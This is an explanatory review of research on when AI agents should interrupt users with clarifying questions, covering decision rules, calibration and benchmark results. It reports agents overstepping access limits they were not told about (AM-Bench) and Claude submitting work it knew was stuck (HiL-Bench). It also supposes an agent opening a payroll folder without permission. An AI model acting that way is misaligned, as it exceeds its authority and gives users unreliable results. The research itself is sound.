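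The students wanted notifications about their current task at a fine or medium breakpoint, while the information was still useful, and all other notifications at a coarse one. By that rule, the accountant's agent should hold a question about the sales report until she leaves the memo. If she has also given it a job for the memo, such as checking a lease date, it should ask questions about that job sooner.

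FlowLight is a desk light that turns red when a programmer's computer activity suggests that she is busy, so that coworkers can see this before they walk over. It doesn't look for breaks in her task. Coworkers decide whether to interrupt, since they know how urgent their question is and may find the answer elsewhere. Züger and colleagues (2017) tested the light with 449 people in 12 countries and found that interruptions fell by 46%. This shows that a rough signal of busyness can be useful in ordinary offices, but not that the remaining interruptions came at better moments. An agent could use the same signal if it can also judge whether its question is worth asking.

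### Coding assistants that offer help unasked

Studies of AI coding assistants come closer to the accountant's situation, because the AI starts the exchange. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study in which an assistant stepped in 229 times. It did so when a developer wrote an ambiguous prompt, declined an edit the AI had proposed, or committed changes (saved a finished set of them to the project's history).

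Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that followed a commit. They engaged with 31% of the offers that followed a declined edit and dismissed 62%. Both patterns held steady throughout the study.

A commit is a clear task boundary, and the result fits the older experiments. But the offers differed in more than timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, which many developers want anyway, whereas after a declined edit it approached someone who had just turned down its help. There were also only 39 declined edits, so the 31% represents 12 cases. A better test of timing would make the same offer at different moments, such as offering a review either at the commit or halfway through the next function.

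*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compares an assistant that only answers prompts with two versions that also step in unprompted. Programmers spent less time making sense of each AI action when the assistant was proactive, and several said that prompting it took more effort. The paper suggests that the proactive versions suited their help to what the programmer was doing. Unprompted messages can therefore be quick to understand, even in the middle of a task. Because the study compares proactive help with prompted help, it cannot show which moments were best for stepping in.

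### When waiting is the wrong choice

Some questions become less useful if they are delayed. If the agent has guessed that it should use calendar quarters and is already writing the report, an answer in seven minutes may come after the draft is complete. A warning that the agent is about to email the wrong people is useless once the email has been sent. Such messages are worth a few seconds of the accountant's time and some irritation, so software that holds questions back needs a time limit or a way to let urgent ones through.

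Some work offers few boundaries to wait for. The average wait for a coarse breakpoint was seven minutes, but the standard deviation was almost ten. Observers also found few visible breaks within the writing of a sentence or a line of code, where typing, deleting and scrolling run together. Practice may make the gaps longer, since Iqbal and Bailey note that skilled people tend to work in larger chunks. Where boundaries are far apart, they propose ranking the moments within a subtask by difficulty, so that a question could arrive while the accountant is formatting a table and not while she is adding up its columns. Using ever smaller boundaries doesn't solve the problem because, as Iqbal and Bailey point out, nobody has shown that waiting for very fine ones is better than interrupting immediately.

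A boundary can also be a bad moment for reasons unrelated to mental load. Coarse breakpoints often mark a switch to music or the news, so an agent that waits for one may interrupt the accountant's rest. Anderson, Ohly and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Social Roles for Interruption Management*, argue that software should also consider which role a person is in. If the accountant closes the memo to phone her child's school, she has reached a coarse breakpoint, but a question about sales records would be unwelcome. They present no data, and their approach would require the software to infer a lot about her private life.

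Finally, the accountant can still interrupt herself when the agent holds its questions back. In a two-week field study, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) turned off people's email alerts. According to the *Oasis* paper, users preferred disruptive alerts to checking for new mail by hand. When an agent stays silent for twenty minutes, the accountant has the same reason to check, because she can't tell whether it is working, has finished or is waiting for her. A small status light showing which of these is true could spare her some checks, though she may find it hard to ignore once it shows that a question is waiting.

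## When is a question to a person worth its cost?

Good timing makes a question less disruptive, but the agent first has to decide whether to ask it. In the sales report example, the agent isn't certain what the accountant means by a quarter. Most files in the folder have names such as "FY26-Q1", so it estimates an 80% chance that she wants fiscal quarters. It could go ahead on that guess or interrupt her work on the memo to make sure.

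### A rule for one question

Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the cost of putting things right if it is wrong, and C the cost of asking. L and C are in minutes of the accountant's time. If the agent goes ahead, she loses nothing with probability p and L minutes with probability 1 − p, or (1 − p)L on average. If it asks, she loses C minutes whatever she answers. The agent should therefore ask when

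(1 − p)L > C

Suppose a question takes eight minutes of her time: two to read and answer it, and six to get back into the memo. If the agent is about to email the report, a wrong guess might take her an hour to fix, because she would have to check a new version and explain the mistake to eleven managers. With a 0.2 chance of a wrong guess, going ahead would take 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of her time on average, more than the question would, so the agent should ask. If the agent will only leave a draft for her to read, correcting a wrong guess might take 20 minutes. The average is then 4 minutes, so the agent should carry on and write its assumption at the top of the draft.

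That note is part of the calculation, because L is only 20 minutes if she notices the mistake.

The same rule gives a break-even confidence, 1 − C/L. Above it the agent should go ahead, and below it the agent should ask.

| | Question costs 8 minutes | Question costs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess costs 20 minutes | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong guess costs 60 minutes | 87% | 98% |

At 80% confidence, a one-minute question is worth asking even about the draft. A message that lists both definitions and lets her click one may therefore help more than a slightly better guess.

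The rule assumes that her answer is correct. If she is right with probability q, asking still leaves an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and the condition for asking becomes (q − p)L > C. If q is 90%, the question before the email saves 6 minutes on average but takes 8. Someone who habitually confirms everything could easily be that unreliable.

The agent can also raise p without her help, for example by reading last year's report, which might show which quarters the managers received. L and C change as well. An answer loses value as the work proceeds, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly. C rises when several agents want her attention.

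### What makes an answer valuable

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. In the email example, it is 12 minutes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Howard argued that the value of information depends on the consequences of the decision, so probabilities alone can't determine it.

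Suppose the agent is preparing the draft and could ask one of the accountant's colleagues. His answer would move its confidence in fiscal quarters to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. Even at 65%, going ahead with fiscal quarters would lose 7 minutes on average, less than the 8 minutes lost by asking the accountant. The agent would go ahead whatever the colleague said, so his answer has no value here.

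Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to office software in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example, LookOut, read a user's email and could offer to add a meeting to the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this and compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in between, and acted when it was high. An agent with delegated work has less reason to do nothing, since the accountant has already said that she wants a report.

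### A test with language models

Dong and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure that a language model can follow:

1. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability.
2. It works out which action has the highest expected value under those probabilities.
3. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is, re-estimates its probabilities after each one, and averages the value of the best action over all the answers.
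4. It subtracts the value from step 2 and the cost of asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

For the email, the best action without asking has an expected value of −12 minutes, and the best action after a reliable answer has a value of zero. The question therefore gains 12 minutes, or 4 after subtracting the 8 minutes lost to asking. This is the same calculation as in the simple rule, but the longer procedure can also handle many possible intentions and choose between questions.

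The researchers tried it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague description. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal. The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The procedure matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. For Gemini, the combined scores on animals and diseases were as follows:

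| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold of 0.9) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold of 0.9) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold of 0.5) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The comparison gave the alternatives an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of nine settings for each cost, while their own procedure needed no tuning. The bottom row is still a concern, because the model was free never to ask and, with accurate estimates, should not have done worse than zero on average. It evidently overestimated how much its questions would help.

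Dong and colleagues also supplied the possible actions and the questions, and they assigned a fixed penalty to each question. An agent in an office has to come up with the questions itself and guess how much of the person's time each one will take. The interruption studies suggest that this could be a few seconds or well over ten minutes, depending on whether the person goes on to read her email after answering.

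### When the agent's confidence is wrong

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, the guesses it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. If it says 95% when 80% would be accurate, it calculates an expected loss of 3 minutes before sending the email and goes ahead, although the true figure is 12. The accountant then loses 4 minutes more on average than if the agent had asked. If it says 80% when 95% would be accurate, it asks a question that takes 8 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 3. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably calibrated about animals but less so about diagnoses, where more was at stake.

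Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a related result for a system in which a small model can hand its problem to a stronger one partway through an answer. The small model keeps updating its probability of success and hands over when this falls below a threshold. In the notation used above, the simplest version of the threshold is

p < q − C/L + (computing cost saved by stopping)/L

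where q is the chance that the stronger model gets the answer right. Without the last term, this is the rule for a fallible accountant. Shaikh proves that the excess cost of using an estimated probability depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule. The most damaging case is a model that is confident and wrong, since it never hands over.

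In a first test, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand work over to one with 7 billion. Two of Shaikh's three predictions held. The method did better than checking finished answers at the same cost, and the small model's estimate distinguished success from failure more accurately as the model wrote more.

Escalating to a stronger model instead of a person has a predictable price and interrupts no one, but the model can't determine which quarters the accountant has in mind if nothing in the files shows it. An agent therefore needs to identify what kind of doubt it has. It could be 99% sure that its program adds up the columns correctly and have no idea which months belong in them, in which case only the question about the months is worth the accountant's time.

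Two recent methods separate doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's own predictions. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, does this when an agent fills in the settings of a tool. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to get similar estimates by prompting alone, and reports better clarification than existing methods across several benchmarks.

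### Actions that nobody can undo

The rule assumes that someone can make up the loss L and move on. That works for many small mistakes, which average out, but it works badly for a single enormous one. If the agent might delete the only copy of the sales records, L could be 10,000 minutes, and even at 99.9% confidence the expected loss of 10 minutes exceeds the cost of asking. At 99.95%, the agent would go ahead under the rule. No agent is likely to be calibrated well enough to distinguish reliably between those two confidence levels.

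The risk also accumulates. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent in this position. At each step the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. It never sees how risky an action was, and it can't learn by trial and error because an error could be catastrophic, so it has to generalise from what the mentor does. The paper assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

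In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. The result changes if the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known family that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. There is then an algorithm whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero.

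An agent can safely ask less over time if what it has learned from earlier answers covers the new case. Once the accountant has approved several emails of sales reports to regional managers, the agent has good reason to send the next one without asking, but not to send its first email to a journalist. The proofs concern the long run, though, and assume a mentor who always replies, so they don't show how many questions a busy accountant would have to answer in the first month.

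Developers' guidance also recommends pausing just before an irreversible step. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking a question and working on something else meanwhile, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before one. In terms of the rule, working in the meantime lowers C, making choices reversible lowers L, and L jumps when an action is destructive.

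OpenAI's advice on irreversible actions leads to similar behaviour. Neither company gives its models values for L or C, so the models have to judge which actions count.

### Decisions that are not the agent's to make

A confident guess that someone would agree also doesn't give an agent permission. Suppose the agent wants to read the payroll folder to explain a jump in one region's sales, and is 99% sure that the accountant would agree. If she would have to spend 20 minutes explaining after a wrong guess, the expected loss is 12 seconds, and under the rule the agent would open the folder. But it still wouldn't have her permission, and she may not even be the person who can give it. OpenAI's scope of autonomy would settle many such limits in advance.

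Agents seem to be poor at noticing when their instructions leave something unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from an access log, and made parts of the instructions vague or left them out. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, over 20,160 runs. An automatic check recorded whether the agent finished the task and whether it stayed within the limits on what it could access and do.

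| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Did both, if questions had received full answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent has a reason to ask when a missing goal stops its work, but it can keep working when limits are missing. Without the limits, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a limit. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by substituting the results the same agent got with full instructions. Those estimates imply that agents asked in very roughly a third of the runs without a goal, but only about one in 25 of the runs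 without limits.

The 4.7% figure makes the agents look more reckless than they may have been. The researchers judged them by limits nobody had told them about, and deliberately gave them tools that crossed those limits. A person might also use a tool that nobody had forbidden. The runs with vaguely worded limits are fairer evidence because the agents had some warning that a limit existed. They kept to it in 46.6% of those runs, and the estimated benefit of their questions was still only about three percentage points. Huang and colleagues advise users to state beforehand which operations and data are off limits, since agents rarely ask.

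### Do models ask when they should?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks they can't complete without asking questions. Researchers at Scale AI took 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks that leading models could usually complete, and put three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database task, for example, requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could use a tool to question a person, played by a language model. This model gave the missing information if the question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

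Trinh and colleagues measured recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. In the results below, an agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

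| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
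| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The pass rates make the models' judgement look worse than the recall figures do, because an agent had to find every gap in a task to pass. With the average of 3.8 gaps per task, an agent that had a 61% chance of finding each gap independently would find them all in about 16% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts for about 40% of tasks. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. Agents would do better on a real instruction with only one gap. Even so, no model found half the gaps in the software tasks.

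The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they lacked information. Gemini asked broad questions about databases. Claude often noticed the problem but did nothing about it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better calibration would help agents that don't notice a gap in their information, but agents that notice one and carry on also have to learn to act on their doubt.

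Many gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. If Claude had asked all its questions before starting, it would have missed most of what it needed to know.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. Without the bonus, these rewards make a question worthwhile whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of hitting a gap. That suits a benchmark in which missing any gap makes the task fail, but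 it would teach the accountant's agent to treat the colour of a chart as being as important as the definition of a quarter.

Another benchmark from Scale AI includes gaps that don't matter. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the results to see what happened. The 285 altered tasks include some that agents always failed, some with varying outcomes, and some in which agents reliably worked out the missing information. On the 100 tasks that involved using a range of online tools, the scores were:

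| Model | Passed without asking | Passed with a simulated user to ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions raised every model's score substantially, but no model scored as high as it did with full instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run, although a fifth of the tasks needed no question. Asking often also helped GPT-5.2 on software repairs, where it asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs on those tasks, and its score did not improve.

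Pu and colleagues also report the gain per question, which makes models that seldom ask look better than they are. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure of all on simulated office work, where it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than five points. Under the ask-or-proceed rule, an agent should keep asking as long as the next question's benefit outweighs the burden of asking it, even if that lowers its average gain per question.

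In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, they changed what the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user and counted its questions over 300 runs.

| Description of the user in the prompt | Questions | Gain in average task progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
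| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

A sentence about the user's time halved the number of questions the agent asked. The most reluctant version gained about 0.13 points of progress per question. The 142 extra questions from the most willing version added about 0.06 points each, so the agent seems to have dropped its less useful questions first. It also asked more when more was at stake. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the task always failed without the missing information and the user was patient, but 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was very busy. Still, the reluctant version lost almost nine points of progress. The accountant could tell her agent that she is busy, as long as she accepts more wrong guesses.

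Such instructions and other details of the set-up affect how often a model asks, so its published rate can vary between studies. On tasks from the same office benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs in Pu and colleagues' study and 52% in Gulati and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% and 23%, respectively. In *AM-Bench*, the harness had a larger effect than the model on how often agents asked. When instructions were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

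Coding agents can solve more problems with incomplete instructions when a separate agent looks for missing information. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed details from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One agent watched the work for missing information while another edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions. An agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one with full instructions solved 70.4%, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article on the study.

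The pair asked questions on 69% of the problems, with an average of three questions each. On the rest it did about as well as the agent that couldn't ask, so it was mostly right not to ask. The article reports that another model, Kimi K2.6, reached the same 69.4% solve rate in this system but asked questions on 87% of the problems, with almost nine questions each, or about 3.6 times as many questions in total. A benchmark that counted only solved problems would not show this difference.

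Newer models still often fail to ask necessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) tests coding agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-5 mini, with a limit of five questions per task. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's, often missed necessary questions. The paper's own method looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves, much as Howard's theory would suggest, and it had the best combined score for precision and recall with all four models. Success with complete instructions is a poor predictor of success with incomplete ones. Of the five models in *AM-Bench*, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete and the lowest when they were incomplete.

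## How early must the agent get an answer for it to be of use?

The accountant's agent could ask whether she means fiscal or calendar quarters before it opens a file, after it has cleaned the sales records, or when the draft is finished. Her reply takes about two minutes at any of these points, but a later reply leaves the agent with more work to redo. Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how quickly an answer loses its value. Their paper opens with nearly the same case, in which an agent spends 30 actions on a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

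### Why an answer should lose value

Some of an agent's actions depend on the missing detail and others don't. Gulati and colleagues call the share that depends on it the agent's commitment, C(t), where t is the point at which the answer arrives. If VOI(0) is the value of having the information from the start, then

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose the sales report takes 40 actions. The first 10 go on listing files, reading records and removing duplicates, which the agent must do under either definition of a quarter. The other 30 depend on the definition. After 20 actions, the agent has taken 10 dependent ones, a quarter of the whole job, so an answer could still be worth up to three-quarters of its original value. (Gulati and colleagues define commitment as a share of the actions taken so far. By that definition, an agent whose first action depended on the goal would be fully committed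 after one step, so a share of the whole job fits their argument better.)

They reused Pu and colleagues' altered tasks and four kinds of missing information, and expected these kinds to lose value at different rates.

| Missing information | Example | Expected loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce | A written report or a spreadsheet | Fast at first, because almost every later step depends on it |
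| Context: background knowledge | What the company means by an "active" store | Fast at first, for the same reason |
| Input: where to find the data | Which of two folders holds the final records | Steady, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find it by exploring |
| Constraint: a rule for doing the work | Leave out stores that closed during the year | Gradual, with extra work to reconcile a late rule with finished steps |

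The accountant's quarters fit two of these rows. Pu and colleagues class a period of time as a constraint and a company's own term as context, and the quarters are both. The number of steps that depend on an answer is probably a better guide to how early the agent needs it than the kind of answer it is.

The formula also assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions. That is true of a sent email, but an agent can recalculate a total in seconds.

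### Supplying the answer at fixed points

Gulati and colleagues used 84 altered tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas (36 tasks) tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany (30) simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro (18) involves repairing real software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84 tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

Each model tried each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition the model had full instructions, and in another it had incomplete instructions and never got an answer. In the other five, the missing detail arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through.

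The researchers placed those points by first measuring how many actions the same model took on the task with full instructions. If it averaged 20, the 50% answer came at action 10. The answer looked like an ordinary user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it.

The score is pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. With exactly three attempts, a model gets 1 for a task if any attempt passes and 0 otherwise, and the researchers averaged these results. Pass@3 is higher than the ordinary success rate. An agent that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78.

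In the results below, a pair is one model on one task. The table omits constraints on MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany, where full instructions made no difference to the score.

| Benchmark and missing information | Pairs | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
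| MCP-Atlas: context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany: goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany: input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
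| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

### How fast goals and inputs lose value

The value of an answer falls most steeply for goals on MCP-Atlas. Full instructions raised the score there by 0.40. An answer 10% of the way through the task raised it by 0.38, an answer at 30% raised it by 0.10, and answers at 70% or later didn't raise it at all.

These tasks are short, at 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% answer arrived at the first or second action. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% answers arrived at the same action. The result therefore shows that agents used a goal well if they had it almost immediately, but not whether an agent on a 500-action job has 50 actions to ask or only two.

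On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got an answer about the goal 90% of the way through the task scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that got no answer. These late answers kept about two-thirds of the value of full instructions. The formula implies that the agents were at most a third committed by that point, even though nearly every step is supposed to depend on the goal. More likely, they were committed and redid the work. Software repair tests check only the final code, so a rewritten repair counts as much as one that was right from the start.

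However, some of the answers counted as late on SWE-Bench Pro came no later than the early ones. A few tasks needed 100 or more actions, but others needed only one, and in those all five answers arrived at action 1. Gulati and colleagues kept the one-action tasks to preserve the sample size, which makes the decline look less steep than it is.

According to the paper's abstract, answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10% of the task, while answers about missing inputs keep theirs until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas scores don't support this contrast. When an input was missing, full instructions raised the score by 0.24, an answer at 10% raised it by 0.13, and answers at 30% and 50% each raised it by only 0.03. Answers about the goal raised it by 0.10 at 30% and 0.04 at 50%, so they kept their value at least as well. Both kinds of answer stayed useful for longer on SWE-Bench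 Pro, so the benchmark seems to matter more than the kind of information.

The evidence on constraints comes only from SWE-Bench Pro, where the score fell gradually from 0.81 to 0.68 as answers came later but stayed above the 0.56 agents scored with no answer. On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.12 with both full and incomplete instructions, and on TheAgentCompany they never passed. The context results come from 17 pairs. In the 12 from SWE-Bench Pro, agents did worse with full instructions than with incomplete ones, which is almost certainly due to chance.

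### Is a late answer worse than none?

The abstract also states that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. But of the table's 18 scores for answers at 70% and 90%, ten are above the score for no answer, two are equal to it, and six are below it.

Three of those six are lower by only 0.01. The largest gap, 0.20, is for context on MCP-Atlas and comes entirely from one of five pairs. The most serious case is a missing input on MCP-Atlas, where an answer at 90% scored 0.25 instead of 0.33, a difference of two or three pairs out of 28. The researchers tested only for significant improvement, so their test couldn't have established harm.

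A late answer can introduce new errors. In one example from the paper, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. When they converted the finished figures, they sometimes made rounding errors or formatted the numbers inconsistently. The accountant could reasonably expect a few such mistakes if she corrected the quarters in a nearly complete draft, but on this evidence she should still make the correction.

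The test for improvement found reliable gains only when the missing information was a goal or constraint, agents always failed the task without it, and the answer came no later than 30% of the way through. The samples are so small that the test could easily have missed a real benefit. For example, the fall from 0.78 to 0.39 on MCP-Atlas represents a change from 14 pairs to 7. The pairs also overlap, because the same task appears once for each model.

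The comparison with no answer isn't quite like for like either, because the no-answer column can include up to four more pairs than the timed conditions. For goals on SWE-Bench Pro, the no-answer score of 0.46 is consistent with 11 successes in 24 pairs, while the timed conditions have 21 pairs. If the three extra pairs all failed, the no-answer score for the matching 21 would be 0.52, which would shrink the advantage of a late answer.

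TheAgentCompany has larger samples, but its tasks were too hard for these models. When the goal was the altered part, they scored only 0.20 even with full instructions, so an answer could add at most 0.08. Scores this close to zero leave little room for timing to matter (a floor effect). Gulati and colleagues also pool results from all three benchmarks, but TheAgentCompany supplies 63% of the goal pairs, so the pooled curve is much flatter than the one for MCP-Atlas.

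They argue that the timing pattern depends on the tasks, not the models. Their evidence is Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two models rank results identically and is around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany, and between 0.34 and 0.67 across all benchmarks. But τ would also be high if the models only agreed on which tasks are hard, and agreement was strongest on the benchmark where timing mattered least.

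The experiment also differs from a real question in that the agents didn't ask for the detail, and many probably didn't know they lacked it. An agent that has asked about quarters knows which steps depend on the answer and can leave them until last, so the answer might stay useful for longer than these scores suggest.

### Work that a late answer wastes

An agent can pass a task and still have wasted much of its effort. To measure this, Gulati and colleagues compared the actions an agent took before it got the answer with those it took in a run with full instructions. They counted an earlier action as wasted if its effects were absent from the run with full instructions.

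| Benchmark | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, share of earlier actions | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| MCP-Atlas, share of earlier actions | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, number of actions | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The number of wasted actions grows faster than the shares do, because a later answer also comes after more actions. In a 49-action office task, the agent would waste about one action if the answer came 30% of the way through, and between nine and ten if it came 90% of the way through.

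In the office tasks, agents wasted none of their first few actions, because they had to open a browser and find the right page whatever the missing detail turned out to be.

Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because an action that a fully instructed agent would skip can still be useful. In one of their examples, an agent doesn't know which table holds the customer records, so it lists the tables and examines their columns. A fully instructed agent wouldn't need that search, but it may lead this agent to the right table without asking a question.

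### When models ask of their own accord

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to question a simulated user. Each model did 100 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Total questions | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through |
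| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – |

The prompt told the models that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it, so they might ask even less in ordinary use. But Pu and colleagues used the same wording and recorded the higher rates mentioned earlier.

Almost three-quarters of the first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. For questions about goals, that conclusion depends on the steep decline on MCP-Atlas. But these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where answers about goals made no clear difference at any point. The models asked late, but the experiment can't show how much the delay hurt their performance.

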